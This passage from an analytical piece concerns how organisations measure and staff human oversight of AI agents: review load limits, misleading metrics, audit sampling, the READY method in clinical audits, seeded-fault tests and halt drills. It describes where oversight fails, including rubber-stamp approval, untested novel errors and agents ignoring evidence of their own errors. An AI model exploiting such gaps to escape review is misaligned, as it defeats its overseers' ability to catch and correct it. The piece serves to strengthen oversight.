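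Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each person's review load according to how risky the work is. They would track the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item, escalations, overrides and seeded faults caught. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers, much as a team has to act when it exceeds an error budget.

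Each of these measures can mislead if a manager uses it alone:

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Well below the machine's error rate | The AI system has improved since somebody last measured its errors |
| Time per review | Falls as the queue grows | Reviewers have gained experience or the cases are simpler |
| Age of the queue | Rises from week to week | One unusual case is holding up the rest |
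| Disagreement with the machine before seeing its verdict | Close to zero | The machine and the reviewers are both usually right |
| Seeded faults caught | Falls over several months | The newer test cases are harder |

When the volume is high, Ghanem expects people who audit a sample of the machine's actions, within limits set in advance, to catch a larger share of errors than people who have to approve every action, because people who approve hundreds of requests a day stop reading them.

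This is plausible, but a small random sample wouldn't be enough. If auditors examine a random 10% of actions and catch 90% of the errors in them, they catch only 9% of all errors. Even very careless approval might do better. Auditors would have to choose the riskiest actions or examine a much larger share. Audits also find errors only after the action, so they suit reversible actions, where Ghanem mainly recommends them, rather than irreversible ones such as sending a patient home with an undetected bleed.

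### How much human review a system needs

Workload also depends on how many cases the AI system sends to people. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents READY, a method for estimating how much review an AI agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. An organisation first specifies the work, what counts as doing it correctly and the reliability it wants. READY then searches for the oversight policy that meets this target with the least review. One possible policy is to send a case to a person when the agent reports low confidence. Finally, READY tests the chosen policy on cases that were not used to select it.

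Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent had to decide from a patient's record whether acute kidney injury developed within 48 hours of a CT scan. It had to find the relevant blood tests, apply the clinical criteria, and state its verdict, evidence and confidence.

Two of the agents, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases without human review. But to qualify at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. A hospital that chose between them by accuracy alone would pick GPT-5.4, and its clinicians would have to do 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits.

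These percentages depend on what the organisation assumes about its reviewers, because READY requires a model of human oversight as an input. They don't measure how good the clinicians are. Sonnet 5 gets 725 of 1,000 audits right and needs at least 35 more to reach 76%. If reviewers corrected every mistake they saw, reviewing a random 13% of cases would be enough. The reported share is more than twice that, which must reflect some combination of fallible reviewers, a margin for statistical uncertainty, and confidence scores that direct reviewers to the wrong cases.

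Measuring a team's catch rate would make the method more informative about that team. Suppose the 296 cases that go to review include 120 wrong verdicts and 176 right ones, and reviewers wrongly change 5% of the right ones, or about 9. A team that corrects 70% of the wrong verdicts brings the total to 725 + 84 − 9 = 800 correct audits, or 80%. With the same agent, policy and number of reviews, a team that corrects 35% reaches 758, or 75.8%, and just misses the target.

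At 76% reliability, almost a quarter of the audits are wrong. That may be acceptable for a first look at old records, but a hospital would presumably want a much higher target for decisions about current patients, and so would need more review or better reviewers.

### Rare and novel failures

Seeded faults work best for measuring how people handle common errors of a known kind. They are much less useful for rare and serious errors, because the organisation has few examples to seed. Suppose 3 of the 20 test cases represent grave failures and the team catches all three. With a uniform prior, the 95% interval for its catch rate on grave failures runs from 0.40 to 0.99, so the team may catch nearly all of them or miss more than half.

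An organisation can plant serious errors as tests more often than such errors occur naturally but, as already described for experiments, people who expect errors may catch more of them. Regular tests might also improve oversight by keeping people alert, in which case the higher catch rate would be real for as long as the tests continued.

Novel failures are harder to test for, because nobody can seed an error that nobody has thought of. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood through the skin. Most of these devices are far less accurate on darker skin, but researchers in earlier studies considered the error acceptable, and the US Food and Drug Administration did not issue a formal alert until 2021. A hospital testing its staff with seeded faults in 2015 would probably have left this error out, because the test's designers would not have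 considered it a fault.

Oversight is also harder to measure when AI agents carry out long tasks. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by such agents and found that the original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model did the classification, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the pattern suggests that a test with errors only in the final output would not measure how well overseers notice problems early, which is much of their job.

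Reid and colleagues propose a test that covers more of this work. Reviewers would use the records of completed tasks to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have intervened. The organisation would measure how accurate the reconstruction was and how long it took. This tests whether people understand the system well enough to recognise an unfamiliar problem, although understanding a failure afterwards is easier than noticing it at the time.

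Kroll and colleagues approve of deliberately causing failures to see how an organisation responds, but warn that the exercise becomes dangerous if people think it has solved the safety problem. The danger is greatest when the results are good, because a team that has caught 195 of 200 seeded faults may be tempted to cut its staff, even though the test measured the fully staffed team and included only errors that somebody had foreseen.

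### Qualities that seeded faults leave out

When a radiologist reports a seeded fault, they usually only have to correct one scan, and nobody loses money or misses a deadline. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the same radiologist would suspend the tool on a busy night or contradict the consultant who chose it. Kroll and colleagues think that such an objection succeeds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. A hospital can check whether it has written this decision down, but it will find out whether it follows the decision only when stopping the tool would cause a serious loss.

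Most tests also don't measure cooperation between departments, because they usually end when the first reviewer catches the error. The hospital wouldn't learn whether the radiologist's correction reached the safety office, or whether the IT department knew how to turn off the tool.

Moral recognition is also difficult to test because somebody has to decide what counts as unfair. An organisation can add unfair rankings to a hiring tool's output and count how many the personnel managers reject. But if the people who design the test share the managers' assumptions, both will overlook the same kind of discrimination. Diversity might help, since people with different backgrounds notice different hazards. Kroll and colleagues point out, however, that researchers have studied diversity's link to productivity and profit more often than its link to safety, which needs more empirical study.

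Drills can measure some of what seeded faults miss. Ghanem recommends timing how long an organisation takes to halt a system in a drill. A hospital could simulate a bad update to its head-scan tool without telling the night shift, and record when a radiologist first objected, when the safety office heard about it and when somebody switched the tool off. If the last step took six hours because the only manager with the authority to do it was asleep, the hospital would have found a weakness that seeded scans could not reveal. It could run only a few such drills a year, so it would learn where the process fails long before it could estimate how often.
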